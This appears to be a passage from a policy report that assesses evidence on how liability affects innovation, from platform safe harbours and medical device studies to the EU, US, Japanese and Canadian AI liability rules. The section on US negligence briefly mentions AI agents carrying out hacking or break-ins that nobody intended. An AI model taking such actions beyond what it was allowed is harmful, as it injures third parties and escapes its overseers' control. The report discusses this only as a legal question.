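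The newest survey has similar weaknesses. Advanced Television's *Copyright, AI regulation important to UK investment* (2025) describes a poll, commissioned by CCIA's research arm, of 500 developers, investors and others working in British AI. The study presents scenarios for annual AI investment with and without a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. It concerns what counts as infringement more than who pays for harm, and it mixes investors with developers, who would benefit directly from the exception.

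### NERA's estimate of 4.25 million jobs

In 2017 the consultancy NERA estimated that the United States would lose 4.25 million jobs and about $440 billion of GDP over ten years if safe harbours were weakened. NERA wrote the report for the Internet Association (2017), a trade group for internet companies, which called it the first quantitative measure of the value of these laws.

NERA assumed that without safe harbours, search engines would show more advertisements and cloud services would charge higher prices. It used a survey of consumer choices to estimate how many customers these services would lose. According to the Internet Association's *Eliminating Internet Safe Harbors Hurts US Economy*, the combined revenue of the two services would fall by 10%. NERA then applied that 10% to the whole internet sector, including internet access, telephony, social media and e-commerce, and converted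 the lost revenue into $44 billion of GDP and 425,000 jobs a year. The published totals are these annual figures multiplied by ten.

Search and cloud services make up 18% of the sector, so more than four-fifths of the estimate comes from businesses whose customers NERA did not study. If only search and cloud services lost revenue, in proportion to their share of the sector, the loss would be about $8 billion and 77,000 jobs a year. The true figure could be higher or lower than NERA's, because social networks may depend more on liability protection than search engines do, while internet telephone services probably depend on it less.

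NERA's total of 4.25 million lost jobs is also misleading. It is consistent with NERA's total of $440 billion in lost GDP over ten years only if the economy is short of the same 425,000 jobs throughout and NERA counts each of them ten times. NERA's annual figures imply about $104,000 of GDP per job, so if the country lost another 425,000 jobs every year and never recovered them, the lost GDP would be about $440 billion in the tenth year alone. The estimated loss of $44 billion a year was about 0.2% of American GDP in 2017.

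Even the annual figures are probably too high as an estimate of the net loss. People who cancel a cloud subscription will spend much of the money on something else, and some of the workers will find other jobs. The estimate also depends on the increases NERA assumed in the number of advertisements and in prices. The calculation concerns customers of existing services, so it does not measure innovation.

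Oxera reports that another consultancy, Copenhagen Economics, put intermediaries' contribution at 1.4% of European GDP in 2012 and their potential contribution at 1.3% of Indian GDP in 2015. These figures are easy to confuse with NERA's, but they measure the size of the industry. They would equal the cost of stricter liability only if the industry could not exist without its present protection.

NERA's totals also leave out losses to the people whom safe harbours harm. A commentary on Content Cafe, a site sympathetic to copyright owners, called the job figure unconvincing and estimated that safe harbours cost the recording industry up to $1 billion a year in licence fees on YouTube alone. That estimate comes from an opponent of safe harbours and deserves the same scrutiny as NERA's.

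In a comment on a federal proposal to narrow Section 230, Ellig pointed out that even a reliable estimate of lost start-ups would not show whether a law was harmful. If weak liability had encouraged too many start-ups by letting them leave the cost of injuries to others, losing some could be a benefit. He argued only that the proposal could easily change investment by more than $100 million a year, enough to require a full analysis of its costs and benefits.

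## Product liability and innovation in medical devices, aircraft and vaccines

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by their defective products, such as an artificial hip that breaks, whereas the platform laws concern what users do. Economists also have better data on product liability. They can count injuries as well as investments, and some compare thousands of narrow technologies instead of a handful of countries.

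Manufacturers were once nearly immune from liability. In 1842 an English court held that the maker of a stagecoach was not liable for a postal worker's injuries, and according to Spier and Van Loo, similar protection lasted until strict liability replaced it in the 1960s. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) concludes that the case for this kind of liability is weak for many products, because regulators already set safety standards and companies that sell dangerous goods lose customers. That reasoning works less well for bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, because they are not the company's customers.

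### Liability costs and research spending

A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to avoid new products, because nobody knows yet how they might injure people, but it also has a reason to develop safer ones. To find out which effect was larger, Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s. They measured liability by the cost of liability insurance and innovation by research spending relative to sales.

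Firms with higher liability costs generally did more research. At the sample mean, liability raised research intensity by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 3% of its sales on research would have spent about 3.5%. The relation turned negative at "very high levels of liability costs". Viscusi's Cato Institute article, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, similarly places the turning point at very high injury costs relative to sales. A legislator cannot tell from either description whether the turning point is 1% of sales or 20%.

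The drug industry gives some idea of how large liability costs are relative to sales. Viscusi, Moore and Albright (1994), in *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989*, found that federal court awards against 18 drug companies peaked at 0.05% of sales in 1986. This figure excludes state courts, legal fees and settlements, and the parties settle 95% of the claims that plaintiffs do not drop. If settlements cost as much per claim as court cases, including them would raise the peak to about 1% of sales.

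Liability costs for individual products can far exceed an industry average of 1% of sales. According to Viscusi, G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive coil, about 14% of the product's $11 million annual sales. It won the cases but still discontinued the coil. Merrell Dow's legal expenses for Bendectin, then the only approved prescription drug for morning sickness, nearly equalled the drug's annual sales before the company had lost a case.

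The positive correlation may also arise because research raises liability costs. Viscusi and Moore found that industries with many patents and rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales. Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, but firms that do a lot of research may also pay more for insurance because they sell more untested products. The correlation is stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. This is consistent with firms doing research in response to lawsuits over defective designs, but new products would attract more lawsuits than new processes in any case. Viscusi accepts that causality is hard to determine.

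Later economists cite this work as evidence that liability usually encourages innovation, while Viscusi emphasises the harm at high levels of liability and concludes that liability often blocks inventions that would prevent accidents. The effect on innovation was positive at the sample mean, so his warning applies mainly to the most heavily sued firms. However, *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction*, which used industry totals instead of data on individual firms, linked greater liability to less research and fewer new products.

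### Damage caps and medical device patents

Changes in state law provide a better test because they alter liability without any decision by the inventor. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) studied caps on non-economic damages, which compensate for harms such as pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 American states introduced or removed such caps, some more than once. The caps mainly affected doctors, who faced smaller malpractice claims.

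Galasso and Luo begin with a model of a doctor who chooses between an existing treatment and a new one. The treatment's value to the doctor is

value = b − rH

Here b is the benefit to the patient, r the risk of a bad outcome, and H the cost the doctor expects to bear after a bad outcome. A cap on damages lowers H. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Benefit, b | Risk, r | Value without a cap (H = 0.5) | Value with a cap (H = 0.2) |
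|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing treatment | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Safer new device | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| More effective but riskier new device | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Without a cap on damages, the doctor buys the safer device even though it helps patients slightly less than the existing treatment. Galasso and Luo call this defensive adoption, buying or developing safer technology to reduce the risk of being sued. With a cap, the doctor no longer wants the safer device but would buy the riskier one, which liability had kept off the market, so the safer device's inventor loses a market and the riskier device's inventor gains one. In the model, the loss is larger when the existing treatment is risky, because there are then more ways to improve on its safety.

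To see which effect dominated in practice, Galasso and Luo compared device patents by inventors in each state before and after its cap changed, relative to other states. Their basic equation is

log(patents) = β × cap + state effects + year effects

The state effects remove permanent differences, such as California's large device industry, and the year effects remove national trends. Patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in force. A typical state without a cap produced 28 device patents a year, so a 14% drop would mean about four fewer.

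Several details fit the defensive-adoption explanation. Patenting fell much more in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics, and non-medical measuring instruments showed no effect. Most of the decline came more than five years after a reform, which is reasonable given how long research projects take. The caps reduced patents in the middle of the citation range but had no detectable effect on the most or least cited, so liability seems to have encouraged useful improvements more than breakthroughs.

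Most of the decline came from inventors in the state that had passed the reform. The reason for this is less obvious. A device company in Ohio sells to hospitals throughout the country, so an Ohio cap should hardly change its market. Galasso and Luo partly explain the local effect by noting that practising doctors invent many devices and respond to the law where they work. If so, the result may not apply to industries whose customers do not design the products.

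The caps may also have reduced manufacturers' liability, since most of the caps applied to injury claims of every kind. Galasso and Luo give this little weight because federal regulation of devices overrides some state claims against manufacturers. But in later research they describe the extent of that protection as unclear until a Supreme Court decision in 2008, three years after these data end. The 14% fall in patenting could therefore reflect lower liability for both doctors and manufacturers. Either way, lower liability went with less patenting, the opposite of what the reformers predicted.

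### Jaw implants and the suppliers of plastic

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found a large chilling effect when they studied a different kind of defendant, a materials supplier. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its product in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but several years later they noticed implants breaking apart and patients losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic.

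Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from selling it. It faced 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Silicone suppliers faced a similar wave of claims over breast implants.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including pacemakers and heart valves. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992. In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The association wanted Congress to change the law, so the survey might deserve less weight, but the withdrawals are documented.

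Galasso and Luo measured the consequences using 46,645 device patents from 1985 to 1995, which the patent office had sorted into nearly 2,700 narrow categories. They counted a category as implant technology if at least 80% of its patents were for implants, and compared these categories with other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves could have discouraged inventors.

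After 1990, non-implant device categories averaged 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had previously averaged 0.52 fewer than the others, so their expected average without the lawsuits was about 1.54. The actual average was 0.56 lower, a shortfall of 36%. Implant patenting still grew, but more slowly than patenting of other devices.

| Comparison | Result after 1990 |
|---|---|
| Implants and other devices | 36% shortfall in implant patents |
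| The same, without firms that patented both kinds | Shortfall of 0.46 patents a year per category, instead of 0.56 |
| American and foreign firms | American implant patents fell by a further 0.34 a year per category |
| British patents granted to applicants from outside the United States | No detectable change |
| FDA applications for the highest-risk devices | About 50% shortfall for implants |
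| Polymers used in implants and other chemicals | No detectable fall in polymer patents |

This evidence is much stronger than that from the cloud or platform studies. Implant and non-implant patenting had followed similar trends before 1990. The result also holds when growth is measured proportionally rather than absolutely, a change that greatly altered Lerner and Rafert's estimate. Foreign firms are a useful check on whether demand fell, because they sold to the same American patients but could more easily buy plastic from suppliers outside the United States. If patients had lost confidence in implants, foreign inventors should have cut back as well. Hospital data on 32 procedures show no significant drop in demand either.

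The FDA result is less certain than the patent result. It is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the analysis, and the 50% figure comes from a version that omits two types of pacemaker component with very large numbers of applications.

Galasso and Luo also estimated that patients and companies lost between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year across pacemakers, heart catheters, and artificial knees and hips. The amount depends on how many hospitals would have adopted each missing device. They call the calculation illustrative. It uses data from about two decades later to value the missing devices and does not fully count the injuries some of them might have caused.

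### What the 1998 law changed

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the act, suppliers of raw materials or components can ask a court to dismiss them early from an implant lawsuit if they did not help design, test or make the implant and what they supplied was not defective. The implant's manufacturer remains liable.

The Act shortened suppliers' lawsuits more than it changed who won them. American courts already had doctrines that protected suppliers of sound materials, and DuPont had won its trials under them. In the investor's formula, the chance of an adverse judgment was already close to zero, but the cost of defending a case was enormous. Suppliers invoked the Act five times in its first 18 years and won every time.

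Implant patenting began to recover soon after 1998 and caught up with other devices four or five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence that the Act helped, because the difference between the periods before and after it is significant only at the 10% level, and device makers had meanwhile found other suppliers and offered suppliers better guarantees against lawsuits. The inventions missing from the 1990s were probably lost permanently rather than postponed, since patenting did not later rise above its normal level.

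### Device makers during lawsuits

Manufacturers that patients sued directly behaved differently from DuPont. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They matched each company's applications to the FDA with 37 groups of federal lawsuits, which contained 215,483 cases against 16 of the companies. The paper appeared in a journal as Galasso and Luo (2026).

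In product categories that eventually attracted lawsuits, a company applied to sell at least one new device in 37% of the years without active litigation. During litigation, that share fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Other companies selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new ones, but their decline was about half as large. Neither group cut back in other categories, even closely related ones.

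The decline lasted throughout the litigation, typically about seven years, and ended around the second year after it. Launches did not recover even during the longest cases, as they should have if companies had only needed time to develop something safer. Galasso and Luo suspect that companies were waiting because a plaintiff's lawyer may present a redesign as proof that the original was defective. In this respect, the lawsuits delayed improvements that liability is supposed to encourage.

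Research did not slow down. If anything, patenting rose, and a larger share of patents concerned safety during lawsuits. Devices launched during and after litigation also appear to have been safer, because a smaller proportion of the FDA's problem reports about them involved injury or death. But the reports do not show how many people used each device, and doctors may have avoided using a controversial type of implant in their sickest patients, which would make the newer devices look safer than they are.

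Something else might have caused both the lawsuits and the decline in new products. Galasso and Luo tried to account for this by using a feature of US regulation. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices report problems in summary form and kept these 5.8 million reports out of its public database. Reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. When Galasso and Luo compared companies that faced more or fewer suits for this reason, they found an even larger decline in new products. Their method assumes that hiding a report affects new products only through lawsuits. This is debatable, because doctors could not see the hidden reports either and may have kept buying the devices.

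A second test used the 2008 Supreme Court decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which barred many state claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices, and the estimated effect on new products was again negative. But the main estimate fell by half when Galasso and Luo allowed each company to follow a separate trend in each of 938 narrow technologies. The sample also contains only 28 litigated product categories.

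The study on damage caps measures the effect of changing the lawsuits that people expect, while this later study looks at companies already in court. A company may invest in safety for years to avoid a lawsuit and still postpone its next product once it is sued. Expected liability can therefore encourage innovation overall even if each case interrupts it.

### Why suppliers left and manufacturers stayed

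DuPont could stop selling to implant makers and lose almost no revenue, because those sales were worth only about 0.005% of what polymer suppliers earned elsewhere. A company that makes only heart valves would have to close to avoid the liability risk. To stay in business, it has to accept that risk or reduce it, which it can do because it designs the valve. DuPont could not have made Vitek's jaw joint safer without becoming an expert in jaw surgery, and its plastic also went into thousands of other products.

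Galasso and Luo's model of the implant market shows how this leads to withdrawal. Suppose that demand from implant makers is 1 − p, where p is the price of the material, and that each unit sold brings an expected legal cost of l. Producing the material costs nothing extra. The supplier's profit from implants is

(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, where l is the legal cost per unit, and its profit is then (1 − l)²/4. With no liability, the price is 0.50 and the profit 0.25. If l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and the profit falls to about 0.06. Once l reaches 1, no price that customers would accept covers the legal cost, and the supplier stops selling to implant makers. Its profits elsewhere stay the same, so it has little reason to cut its own research. This matches the data, in which even DuPont's polymer patents did not decline.

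Some suppliers kept selling to implant makers but required them to cover any legal costs and show proof of insurance. Such a promise from a small company is worth little if the lawsuits would bankrupt it. Vitek's patients sued DuPont because Vitek could not pay damages. The six largest device companies reduced their implant patenting less than the others, perhaps because suppliers could trust their guarantees or because the companies could afford to look abroad for materials.

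Supplier liability may still be useful when a manufacturer cannot pay for the injuries it causes. A liable supplier will charge more for its material, and the higher price may keep dangerous products off the market. Galasso and Luo acknowledge this argument, but supplier liability works well in this way only if the supplier can tell safe customers from dangerous ones. DuPont could not, so it treated a reliable pacemaker company and a careless jaw implant company alike. Patenting fell for highly cited inventions as well as for marginal ones.

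Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever a large supplier serves many industries, its customers include small firms that could go bankrupt, and neither side can easily predict the harm. They mention chips, engines and batteries, and suggest that robotics and artificial intelligence might also meet these conditions.

### Light aircraft

Small aircraft last for decades, so a manufacturer can face a lawsuit over one it built a generation ago. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined models in 1986 and blamed liability. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which exempted manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old.

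Cessna resumed production after the Act, which is some evidence that the law affected output. Deliveries also grew in the late 1990s but stayed far below their 1978 level. The booming economy would have helped sales in any case, and the earlier collapse had other possible causes, including expensive fuel and a large stock of used aircraft. National totals cannot separate these influences from the effect of the law. The Act gave the most relief to established companies with thousands of old aircraft still flying. A new company had none, so the 18-year age limit on claims would do little for it until its first aircraft reached that age, although investors might value the limit on future claims.

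The evidence on safety is better. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) tested whether liability makes customers less careful. A pilot who can expect compensation from the manufacturer has less reason to spend money on maintenance or to avoid bad weather. Manufacturers become exempt from liability once an aircraft is eighteen years old, so the researchers compared accident rates before and after that age, allowing for the general effect of ageing. Accidents became less likely once the exemption applied, which supports the theory.

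The Act removed manufacturers' liability for aircraft after 18 years but kept it for new models. By that age, the manufacturer can no longer change how the aircraft was built, so liability can do little to improve the design, but the owner can still decide how to maintain it. The Act's effects therefore do not show that liability made aircraft designs worse. A similar rule might work less well for a product that the manufacturer continues to control after the sale.

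Viscusi cites a broader study in which Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd linked tort reform to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting road accidents. The figure combines several kinds of reform, including damages caps that also protected doctors, so it cannot show how many deaths, if any, product liability itself caused.

### Vaccines and contraceptives

Congress went further for vaccines than for aircraft. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited manufacturers' liability and set up a compensation scheme that does not require claimants to prove fault. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the scheme before they can sue. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, so vaccine buyers share the cost of injuries, which an ordinary immunity would leave entirely to the injured person.

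The usual evidence that this encouraged innovation comes from Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study of the vaccine industry. Galasso and Luo report that she found a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials for new vaccines after three policy changes that favoured existing ones. One was the compensation scheme. The others were a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and a decision by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay for flu vaccination. Both increased demand directly, so the 2.5-fold figure does not isolate the effect of limiting lawsuits. It shows that vaccine companies respond strongly to expected profits, which makes an effect from lower liability plausible.

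The scheme's effect on safety is harder to judge. Manufacturers face less liability for a badly designed vaccine, but vaccines still need FDA approval, and doctors can refuse to use them. Polinsky and Shavell think liability adds least in this situation.

Contraceptives had no such scheme. In the 1980s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive coil, drew claims from 195,000 people, and its maker set up a trust of almost $3 billion to pay them. The injuries were real, and a good liability system would not have ignored them. But the litigation also seems to have frightened companies that made other products. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that favours limits on liability, says that for years after the FDA approved the Copper-T 380A, another coil, no major company would sell it. A very small company began selling it in 1987, without liability insurance and at a price far above what it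 cost to make.

If that account is right, liability moved the product to a company with few assets rather than keeping it off the market permanently. That company could not have compensated many women if the product had harmed them. The case is only an anecdote, but it fits the theory of judgment-proof defendants well.

### Europe and Japan

Most of the cross-national evidence is expert opinion. The management scholar Michael Porter examined more than 100 industries in the major trading nations and wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Viscusi cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report that placed American contraceptive development ten years behind Europe's and attributed part of the gap to liability costs. Both claims are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how much liability contributed. Drug approval, public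 funding and attitudes to birth control also differed between the United States and Europe.

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and Japan passed a similar statute in 1994. Both were close to American law in their wording but differed more in practice. American juries can award punitive damages to punish the company, in addition to compensating the victim, and Viscusi counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million by 2008. The European and Japanese statutes do not provide for punitive damages, so comparing only the legal texts would miss much of the difference in what companies expect to pay.

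The European Commission's evaluations of the 1985 directive have relied mainly on questionnaires, interviews and consultations with manufacturers, insurers, lawyers and consumer groups. These methods can show whether companies consider the rules workable, but as with the investor surveys, their weakness is that respondents don't have to act on their answers. When the EU revised the directive, partly to cover software, business groups again warned of damage to innovation.

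An option in the directive provides a better way to measure the effect. The directive normally excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect, but governments could remove this defence. Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, and Spain removed it for food and medicines. Because the defence matters most for new technology, comparing Spanish drug patents with Spanish patents in other fields, before and after the change, could show whether removing it discouraged research. However, drug companies sell across borders, so any effect of one country's law would be hard to detect.

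Galasso and Luo's comparison of American and foreign implant firms is the most careful cross-country measurement among these studies, though it does not compare national liability regimes. Both groups faced American law when they sold implants in the United States, but American firms depended more on suppliers whom American patients could easily sue. Their patenting therefore fell more than foreign firms' did because of the threat to their suppliers, and might have done so even if the law had completely protected the implant makers themselves.

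## AI liability rules adopted and proposed

The European Union rewrote its 1985 Product Liability Directive partly so that people injured by software could seek compensation under it. The new version, adopted in 2024, is the most important AI liability rule that any of the four jurisdictions has enacted. American lawmakers have proposed far more rules than they have passed, while Japan and Canada still rely mostly on older law.

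### Product liability in the European Union

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the revised directive takes effect in December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so no court has applied it yet.

The 1985 directive covered movable goods, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software supplied without a device. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product whether the customer downloads it, uses it over the internet or buys it inside a machine. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

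Any individual can sue, including a bystander who never used the product, but a company cannot. The usual defendant is the manufacturer, which for software means the developer. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so an injured person could sue the supplier of a language model as well as the maker of the robot that runs on it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer instead. A business that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability.

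The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, libel, discrimination, and financial losses that don't result from one of the listed harms. A user who loses money by following a chatbot's bad investment advice therefore has no claim under the directive, but a user who develops diagnosed depression because of a chatbot might.

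Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the harm. That could be nearly impossible with a large AI model, because the developer holds the evidence and may not understand the model's behaviour. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can therefore order the developer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely, and the developer must then disprove it.

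The most relevant defence for AI is the exception for undiscoverable defects, which is carried over from the old directive and which governments may still remove. Whether a defect was discoverable now also depends on what became known while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Developers may struggle to use this defence for erratic behaviour in general, since they often warn of it in their own safety reports, though a very unusual failure might qualify. A developer that can still update its software is also responsible for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

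A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness caused what the system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims by companies, and claims by individuals over discrimination or purely financial loss, therefore still depend on national rules about fault and proof.

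### Responsibility for what a chatbot writes

In 2026 a court in Munich treated AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results, as the company's own content. The European hosting exemption covers users' material but not a company's own statements, so under the court's reasoning a person libelled by a summary could sue Google without sending a complaint first. Courts in other countries may disagree.

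The same distinction matters under Section 230, which protects American online services from liability only for information that someone else provided. A chatbot draws on other people's writing but composes new sentences, so its developer has probably created at least part of the content. No American court seems to have settled the question.

Courts have made more progress on whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued the developer of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court let her product liability claim proceed in 2025 because it concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The law blogger Bexis (2025) noted in December that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot litigation, and the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026.

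OpenAI has won a libel case without relying on Section 230. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent.

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed ending Section 230's protection against claims over generative AI. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would repeal Section 230 entirely after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Neither change would by itself make a developer liable, and Walters would still have had to prove negligence.

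### Negligence in the United States

Most other American claims over AI depend on state negligence law. Anyone harmed can sue the developer, the business that used the system, or both. The claimant must show that the defendant probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a harm the defendant should have foreseen.

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think it would work better. But she found few precedents on how careful a developer must be. It is also unclear how courts would divide the blame when the developer's training and the customer's instructions both shaped what a model did.

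Liability is most uncertain for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the main US federal hacking law requires proof of intent. It is hard to show that anybody intended a break-in that an agent chose for itself. She quotes law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable.

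One proposal is to treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer pays for the wrongs the employee commits at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a wrong. Software has no legal duties to break, so whoever is treated as the agent's employer would not be liable under this rule unless lawmakers or judges gave agents duties of their own.

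Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that judges have long adapted liability principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company or person that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it, or that the victim was partly to blame. A defendant might therefore still cite the system's autonomy by arguing that its actions were unforeseeable.

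A second California law, SB 243, applies to companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if users might otherwise think it is human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A violation is easier to prove than ordinary negligence because the statute sets out what the operator should have done.

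### Japan and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it contains no fines and creates no right to damages. An injured person has to sue under the general civil code and prove that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally. Japan's strict product liability statute covers only movable goods. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could sue the robot's manufacturer under that statute, even if bad software caused the accident, but someone harmed by an online chatbot could not sue the chatbot's developer under it.

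Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have imposed duties and penalties on companies but would not have let victims sue for breaches. In the common-law provinces, people injured by products generally have to prove negligence, while Quebec's law on unsafe products is closer to the European rule.

Existing Canadian law can handle simple cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. Because he sued the airline, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot's developer was liable.

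### Bills that create a duty of care

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to fill the gap in hacking law with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call described liability for "reckless design" and "reckless deployment", whereas Stanciuc says developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference matters because recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which a careless developer may not have done.

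A separate Senate draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators are John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), and they had published no text by mid-September. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

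These terms describe a duty owed to the government, which may not give an injured person grounds to sue. The draft would also override state AI laws. If that included state negligence claims, and Congress put nothing in their place, the bill could reduce developers' liability while appearing to add to it. Blackburn's draft is clearer about liability. It would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers, allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and let states offer stronger protection.

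### Bills that extend product liability

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, is the most detailed federal proposal in the U.S. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for physical injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, and emotional distress, a much broader range of harms than the European directive covers. Individuals, alone or in groups, could sue, as could state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General.

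The claimant would have four routes:

- The developer designed the system carelessly. She must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- The developer failed to give an adequate warning about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen.
- The system did not do what the developer had expressly promised.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer is then strictly liable, even if it took "all possible care".

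The claimant must show that each element is more likely than not to be true, the ordinary civil standard. In a design case, a court may infer a defect from the accident if such accidents normally result from defects. The bill requires proof of an alternative design only under the first route, so claimants would presumably prefer the fourth where it is available. But the bill does not define an unreasonably dangerous condition for that route, and courts might consider alternative designs anyway.

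Under the bill, a business that uses the system, called a deployer, faces less liability than the developer. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer is in court and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or cannot be brought into court, the deployer may have to pay in its place.

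Developers could not use contracts to escape these rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, whenever the harm occurred. Developers could therefore face claims over products they had priced and insured under different law.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, is narrower. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If the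 final text follows that description, victims may find it easier to show that an action was unintended than to prove a defect.

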